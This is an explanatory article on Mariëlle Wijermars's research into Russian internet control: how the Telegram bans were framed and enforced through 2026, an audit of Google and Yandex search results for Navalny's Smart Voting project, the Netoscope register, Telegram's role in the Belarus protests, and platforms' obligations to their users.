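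Later that year Yandex sold the aggregator and Zen to VK, the Russian company behind the social network VKontakte. In *The limits of compromise*, Dergacheva (2022) blames the break-up of Yandex on its policy of accommodating the Kremlin's political interests.

### Telegram and the framing of internet control

Pavel Durov and his brother Nikolai, the founders of VKontakte, launched the messaging app Telegram in 2013. It also hosts public channels, many of them anonymous, that publish news and political gossip. In 2019 Pavel Durov announced plans for a news aggregator on Telegram, beyond the reach of Russian censorship, and invited the developers of Yandex News to join him.

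By then Telegram was officially illegal in Russia. A 2016 anti-terrorism law required internet companies to give the FSB security service the means to read encrypted messages. Telegram refused, and in April 2018 Roskomnadzor obtained a court ruling to block it. Wijermars suspected at the time that the channels were part of the reason for the block. Mainstream media quoted them, and Kremlin officials received special briefings on what they published.

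Her study of the ban, *Selling internet control* (2021), is about framing, which means presenting an issue so that one definition of the problem and one solution seem natural. If the problem is terrorists planning attacks in secret chats, the solution is to let the FSB read the chats. The problem could also be a company that ignores a court, and then the solution is to enforce the ruling. In a conspiracy frame, foreign enemies are using the app against Russia. All three frames lead to the same ban, but the public has to accept different things in each.

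Wijermars had described the design in a conference paper, *Mass Media and the Legitimation of Internet Control* (2018). She would use mixed methods to follow frames from the policymakers who produced them to the state and semi-independent media that passed them on. She hoped this would help explain why Russians had put up so little resistance to internet restrictions.

She found that the media framed the Telegram ban in more varied ways than the government did. National security was an important frame, but "rule of law" was the most common, and conspiracy framing was rare. This last result is perhaps the most surprising, given that Putin had called the internet a "special CIA project" in 2014. It suggests that an authoritarian government can defend censorship in ordinary terms, as a matter of companies obeying the law like everyone else.

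The "rule of law" frame may be frequent, though, because the ban came out of a court case. Reporters who cover a court case will write about laws, rulings and compliance whether or not they want to defend the government, so counting frames doesn't separate persuasion from routine reporting. It also can't show public support, because it measures what the media published, not what readers believed. Measuring support would require surveys or, better, an experiment in which similar groups read differently framed reports and then gave their opinion of the ban.

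### From the failed ban to the block of 2026

The 2018 ban was a technical failure, and Telegram remained available. According to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026), Roskomnadzor blocked internet addresses that Telegram used, and other services and devices that shared them stopped working, including some water boilers. In 2020 Roskomnadzor lifted the ban and said that Durov had agreed to cooperate against terrorism and extremism.

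After about five years of peace, the authorities blocked voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp in August 2025. They said this would stop scams and prevent the recruitment of Russians for "sabotage and terrorist actions", according to *Russia: Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day*, a statement on the ecoi.net database. In February 2026 Roskomnadzor announced further restrictions because Telegram still did not comply with Russian law. Users reported widespread disruption, which CPJ's *Russia's Telegram throttling another step toward total information control* (2026) dates to 9 and 10 February. Officials again appealed to security and the rule of law, the two frames that stood out in Wijermars's study of 2018.

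This time the block worked much better. By 10 April Telegram was unavailable on both mobile and fixed networks, and about 95 per cent of attempts to connect without a virtual private network (VPN) failed, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Introduces Full Telegram Ban Nationwide*. A VPN gets around the block by sending encrypted traffic through a server elsewhere, often abroad. The state had also acquired deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the traffic itself as well as its destination address. The events of 2026 are consistent with what Wijermars said in 2018 about the limits of blocking, since she described a wider range of methods rather than the end of blocking, but they show that blocking had become much more effective.

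It is hard to say how many people still use Telegram in Russia. In April, Durov claimed that more than 50 million Russians used it every day through VPNs, TechSpot (2026) reported. Estimates of VPN use range from about 20 per cent of the population, according to Russia.Post, to at least 40 per cent, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre. In a country of roughly 145 million people, the lower estimate gives 29 million VPN users, too few for Durov's claim to be true. The higher estimate gives 58 million, nearly all of whom would have to open Telegram daily to match his figure.

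The authorities want Russians to move to Max, a messenger that complies with all Russian laws. It belongs to VK, the company that bought Yandex's news aggregator. Schools, universities and neighbourhood groups have had to move their chats to Max. Durov calls it an app built for surveillance. Ynetnews' *Kremlin tightens web controls as Russians rely on VPNs and multiple phones* (2026), a Reuters report from June, describes people who switch between VPNs, state apps and several phones to reach the services they want.

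The state has since taken action against Durov himself. In July 2026 the FSB charged him in absentia with assisting terrorist activity, according to Kommersant's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). The authorities also designated him a "terrorist" and "extremist" ahead of the September parliamentary elections, as RFE/RL's *Russia Designates Telegram Founder Pavel Durov As A 'Terrorist'* reported. Telegram's overdue fines rose from 45 million rubles in early November to more than 59 million a month later, according to ComNews' *В России долги Telegram по штрафам превысили 59 млн руб* (2026). Officials had opened 33 proceedings to collect the money, but only six were still active.

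## Search engines, platforms and information control across borders

People who use a search engine usually know what they want, unlike readers of a news aggregator, who take whatever stories it offers. To hide something from search users, a censor has to change the results for its name. Shortly before the parliamentary elections of September 2021, a Moscow court ordered Google and Yandex to do roughly that for "Smart Voting", a project of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies* (Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars, 2022) examined what the two search engines then showed.

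### Smart Voting and the court order

Navalny and his associates started Smart Voting in 2018 to stop opposition voters from splitting their votes. If the ruling party, United Russia, has 40 per cent in a district and its three rivals have 25, 20 and 15, United Russia wins although most people voted against it. It loses if enough supporters of the two weakest rivals switch to the strongest. Voters typed in their address, and the project's website or app showed them the candidate most likely to beat United Russia there, often a Communist. Research by Golosov and Turchenko suggests that the strategy worked in the 2019 local elections in Saint Petersburg.

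By the summer of 2021 Navalny was in prison and a court had banned his organisation as "extremist". Roskomnadzor restricted access to the app on 23 August and blocked the website on 7 September. The search engine case, however, was formally about a trademark. Woolintertrade, a Russian company, had registered the name "Smart Voting" in July and then went to court over it. On 3 September the court issued an interim order prohibiting Google and Yandex from using the name in search results "as one of the search keywords".

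The court did not explain how to do this. Search engines can remove a website from their results, or hide it for a narrow query, as they do under Europe's "right to be forgotten". Returning nothing for two ordinary Russian words is much harder. Yandex said it was unclear what the court wanted or how to comply, and announced an appeal.

### How the audit worked

The researchers used an agent-based audit, in which a program imitates a person using a browser. Search results can depend on location, browsing history and the time of the search, so the program kept these as constant as possible. In each round it opened a new Firefox window without cookies or history, connected through a VPN to appear to be in Saint Petersburg, and typed "умное голосование" ("smart voting") into both search engines. It then saved the first page of results, since few people look further.

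The plan was to do this four times a day from 10 September, a week before voting began, to 20 September, the day after it ended. Technical problems, including a change in the code of Google's results page, reduced the number of rounds to one on 14 September, three on the 16th and two on the 19th. The 38 completed rounds produced 731 links, of which 119 were unique.

Two Russian-speaking coders read the linked pages and recorded each page's type, its attitude to Smart Voting and whether it promoted a conspiracy theory about the project, whether involving the Kremlin or the United States. According to the *Appendix for “A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies”* (2022), the coders always agreed on the type of page. They disagreed about the attitude of 24 pages and about conspiracy claims on 26, roughly a fifth each, and settled these by consensus. The findings on which websites appeared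 are therefore more reliable than the findings on bias. A page was also counted each time it appeared, so the coding of one disputed page that ranked highly all week could noticeably change the percentages.

### What Google and Yandex showed

Both search engines returned results for the query throughout the period. Google consistently linked to the Navalny team's Smart Voting pages, including the blocked main website. Yandex linked to that website only on 13 September, which the researchers attributed to the random variation that search engines use to test rankings.

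News media made up the largest group of links on both Yandex and Google. Between 20 and 40 per cent of Yandex's links went to blogs, usually by anonymous writers who often repeated the Kremlin's views. Google showed few blogs and more social media pages, most of which belonged to Navalny's team.

About half of the links on each search engine led to neutral pages. Almost all the others on Google supported Smart Voting. On Yandex, critical pages always outnumbered supportive ones, which never made up more than 30 per cent. Some critics called the project manipulation or a risk to personal data, and others objected to voting for Communists.

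Makhortykh and colleagues describe both sets of results as politically biased. For Google, this is partly a result of the query. A search for a project by name normally returns the project's own website near the top, and that website will support the project. On 11 September, 34 per cent of Google's links were supportive, and 22 per cent led to websites affiliated with Smart Voting. If the coders counted all of the affiliated websites as supportive, they made up almost two thirds of the supportive links that day.

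Yandex also showed more conspiracy claims than Google, usually from pro-Kremlin outlets such as TASS and the television channel REN TV. In one, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, linked Smart Voting to the Pentagon. Even on Google, 16 per cent of links promoted a conspiracy claim on 11 September, though only 3 per cent argued against Smart Voting. Most of the conspiracy pages must therefore have been classed as neutral or supportive, perhaps because they were news reports that repeated an official's accusation. This would fit an audit of 5,280 search results from November 2020, described in CORDIS, the European Union's research database. It found that mass media were the main source of visible conspiracy theories in every country studied.

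### What search results can't reveal

The researchers think Yandex left out the links mostly to comply with an older rule rather than with the court. Search engines in Russia already had to stop linking to blacklisted websites, and Roskomnadzor had blocked the Smart Voting site three days before the audit began.

The blacklist does not explain the blogs or the conspiracy claims. Officials may have asked Yandex to promote them. Its algorithm may also have favoured large, loyal outlets without any request, its users may have clicked on different pages than Google's users did, or bloggers may have written posts to attract people searching for a suddenly popular term. Each of these could produce the same results, so the results alone can't show whether the state requested the ranking. That would take evidence from inside Yandex, such as documents or interviews with engineers.

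The audit started a week after the order, with no earlier results for comparison, so when the researchers write that Yandex "removed" the links, they are inferring this from the links' absence and the contrast with Google. An earlier study by Zavadski and Toepfl found no substantial differences between the sources the two search engines selected. This makes some later intervention more likely, but the study used different queries.

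The researchers acknowledge that using one query, one browser and a commercial VPN limited their study. VPN servers are not always in the country their owners advertise, so the team checked the location with other services. The single query seems the most serious limit, because people who typed "Smart Voting Navalny" may have received quite different results. The team assumed that neither company censored related searches, since nobody had asked the companies to, but did not test this. The researchers suggest that future studies recruit people in Russia to search in their own words.

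Even with these limits, a Google user could find the project's website and social media pages by typing its name, while a Yandex user almost never saw a link to the website on the first page of results. Google users still needed a way around the block to open the website.

### Netoscope and the Belarus protests

Sivetc and Wijermars studied Netoscope, a little-noticed register of Russian domain names suspected of phishing, malware or involvement in botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Its 17 partners include Roskomnadzor, the security company Kaspersky and Yandex, which has used the register since 2014 to exclude malicious websites from its search results. In December 2020 the register contained about 4.7 million names, of which only about 5,000 were malicious at the time.

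The Coordination Center for Russia's national domains, which runs the Netoscope register, does not check what partners report and never deletes an entry. Partners can't see who reported a website, and the website's owner may not learn of the report and has no means of redress. The opposition news site grani.ru, which the authorities blocked in 2014, is labelled "Formerly Malware". Sivetc and Wijermars found no evidence that Roskomnadzor had used Netoscope against unwelcome opinions. But only three partners agreed to an interview, and the secrecy that makes abuse possible would also make it hard to detect.

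With Tetyana Lokot, Wijermars studied Telegram, which had openly resisted an authoritarian government. In August 2020, Alyaksandr Lukashenka claimed to have won the Belarusian presidential election with 80 per cent of the vote, and mass protests followed. Many journalists called them a "Telegram revolution". In *Is Telegram a “harbinger of freedom”?* (2022), Lokot and Wijermars propose that scholars treat platforms as political actors and examine what a platform does, how it presents its actions, and how citizens and officials perceive it. They read statements by Telegram and Durov, 525 articles from four news websites, and 15,755 messages that members of a Minsk protest chat posted on 9 and 10 August 2020.

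Telegram turned on its tools for evading censorship, and later added a Belarusian-language version and stickers in the protesters' white-red-white colors. The same tools kept the chats accessible to the police, who were monitoring them. Because Telegram was reluctant to delete posts, instructions for Molotov cocktails also stayed online, and some members suspected provocateurs of posting them. People seem to have used Telegram mainly because it still worked during the internet shutdown and carried channels they trusted, such as NEXTA_Live.

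Lokot and Wijermars also conclude that protesters became emotionally attached to Telegram and saw it as an ally. The evidence for this is weaker, because the chat contained only 26 direct references to Durov in two months. All were positive, but members of a protest chat on Telegram were likely to think well of the platform anyway.

Wijermars has been sceptical of the "Telegram revolution" label. In Maastricht University's *The revolution will not be telegrammed*, she said that Belarusians relied on leaflets and conversation when the internet was down, and that seeing police arrest and harass protesters brought others onto the streets. "It was about people, not technologies," she said. This is compatible with the research, since Telegram's decisions affected how safely people could protest but didn't cause the protests.

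### What platforms owe their users

As voting began in Russia in September 2021, Google and Apple removed the Smart Voting app from their Russian app stores. The authorities had threatened the companies with heavy fines and their employees in Russia with prosecution. Google later restricted YouTube videos and documents that listed the recommended candidates. Its search engine kept linking to the project during those weeks, so the audit alone would give too favourable a picture of the company. Deleting one named app is also much simpler than carrying out the court's vague order about search.

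Wijermars and Lokot criticised the removal in *The Kremlin forced U.S. tech firms to shut down an app* (Good Authority, 2021). They argued that the Russian government had learned that threats worked, that it would make more demands, and that other autocrats would copy it. Laws that force companies to keep staff and data in a country make such threats easier, which is why some experts call them "hostage-taking laws". Google had also committed to the Global Network Initiative's principles, which ask companies in difficult countries to respect human rights as far as possible and to be able to demonstrate their efforts. Neither company made a formal public statement at first.

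In their study of Telegram, they add that platforms have a duty to be honest about security. People in authoritarian states may go to prison if they misjudge an app's security, yet Telegram advertised its privacy while leaving end-to-end encryption off by default. The two scholars also object that large companies take their responsibilities less seriously in countries that matter little to their business.

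The argument for platforms staying in Russia and complying is serious, and Wijermars and Lokot accept part of it. Russians would lose access to information if the big platforms left, so on this view it is better to give up one app than all of them. According to Mediazona, Apple said in 2024 that disobeying lawful orders could leave it unable to run an App Store in Russia, and that the US government had encouraged companies to keep communications services available to Russians.

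That reasoning is more persuasive for one removal than for many. By April 2026 the Apple Censorship project had counted 761 censored apps in the store's "Utilities" category, which includes VPNs. Russians need VPNs to reach many of the services Apple wants to keep available, so each VPN it removes weakens its case for staying.

Wijermars is also wary of similar rules in democracies. In Maastricht University's *Controlling information in Russia*, she pointed out that Russia justifies its social media laws by citing Germany. Since 2017, Germany has required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful content" within 24 hours of a complaint. She added that Russian censorship goes much further. A Russian law of February 2021 requires social media companies to find and remove illegal content themselves. In CEPA's *Russia’s Social Media Self-Censorship Law is Misguided*, Wijermars warned the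 European Union and Britain, then debating new platform rules, against giving companies this policing role. She wants users to be able to report harmful speech, but also to have clear remedies.

The German precedent probably made Russia's laws easier to defend but didn't cause them, since Russia had started blacklisting websites five years earlier. Wijermars's concern about incentives is stronger and applies to any country. A company that risks a fine only for what it leaves online has good reason to remove too much, as Yandex had under the aggregator law.

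### Blocking in 2026

In July 2026 Wijermars commented for a Ukrainian newspaper on ten years of Russian internet censorship and surveillance, according to the Digital Constitutionalism Network's notice *Mariëlle Wijermars for The Kyiv Independent* (2026). *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) covers almost the same decade with three datasets. The first counts only disruptions that researchers can trace to a deliberate government decision. In Russia these rose from 2021, and faster after the invasion of Ukraine. The second records outages whatever their cause, and has roughly 100 times as many. In the third, volunteers test whether websites and apps open on their own connections. The second and third datasets also show an upward trend since 2022.

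The first dataset misses shutdowns whose cause nobody can prove, the second includes accidents, and the third depends on where volunteers are. Their agreement still makes the trend hard to doubt. But none of them would detect a search engine that moved a critical article from the first page to the tenth, so they can't replace the kind of audit that Wijermars and her colleagues did.

Russia had more internet shutdowns than any other country in 2025, according to Fenbert's *Russia's internet blackouts spread to St. Petersburg, residents say*. They totaled 37,166 hours and affected about 146 million people. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the total must combine outages in different places. The 146 million is about Russia's whole population, and probably includes anyone who lost service even briefly.

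Control has also become more centralised. Internet providers used to block websites in their own ways, with uneven results. A 2019 law requires them to install deep packet inspection equipment, which Roskomnadzor operates directly and the state later used against Telegram. When the regulator blacklisted the website of Human Rights Watch in April 2022, users of many providers lost access at the same time. The equipment still can't always process all traffic, and the government plans to increase the equipment's capacity two and a half times by 2030. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) reported in September that VPNs were being blocked and removed from app stores more often.

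The biggest change is the "whitelist" of approved services that keep working while the authorities shut down mobile internet. The first version, in September 2025, had 57 websites, including RIA Novosti, large banks, VKontakte and Yandex. Mobile connections carry 50 to 70 per cent of Russia's internet traffic, according to OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), and central Moscow went without mobile internet for nearly three weeks in March. In August the digital ministry told hosting companies to move approved websites to separate groups of internet addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026). This would presumably make it easier to cut off everything else.

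These measures change the importance of the indirect control that Wijermars studies. Search ranking matters most when people can open nearly everything a search engine finds. During a shutdown, Russians with a mobile connection can still search on Yandex, but links to websites outside the whitelist don't open, however high they rank. On an ordinary day with a fixed connection, ranking still affects which of the accessible websites people visit.

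### Information control abroad and internet freedom

Wijermars now also studies how Russia controls information outside its borders. She leads the work on Russia in ARM (The Long Arms of Authoritarian States), a project under the European Union's Horizon Europe research programme. ARM also covers China, Ethiopia and Rwanda. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, researchers have paid much more attention to the false stories that such states spread abroad than to the information they suppress. ARM studies suppression within these states, in Europe and among diaspora communities there.

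Suppression is harder to document than disinformation. Researchers can collect a false story and trace who shared it, but if threats make an exiled journalist drop an investigation, there is no article to find. The project runs from January 2024 to February 2027 and is due to produce a catalogue of these states' methods and a set of practical countermeasures, according to Chr. Michelsen Institute's *The ARM Project*.

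She is also researching the politics of internet freedom with Lokot. This work began in 2024 in a working group at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies, according to Maastricht University's *Dr Mariëlle Wijermars*. In a new open-access chapter, "Telegram as a Developing Political Actor", the two return to their earlier case and develop their idea of platforms as political actors.
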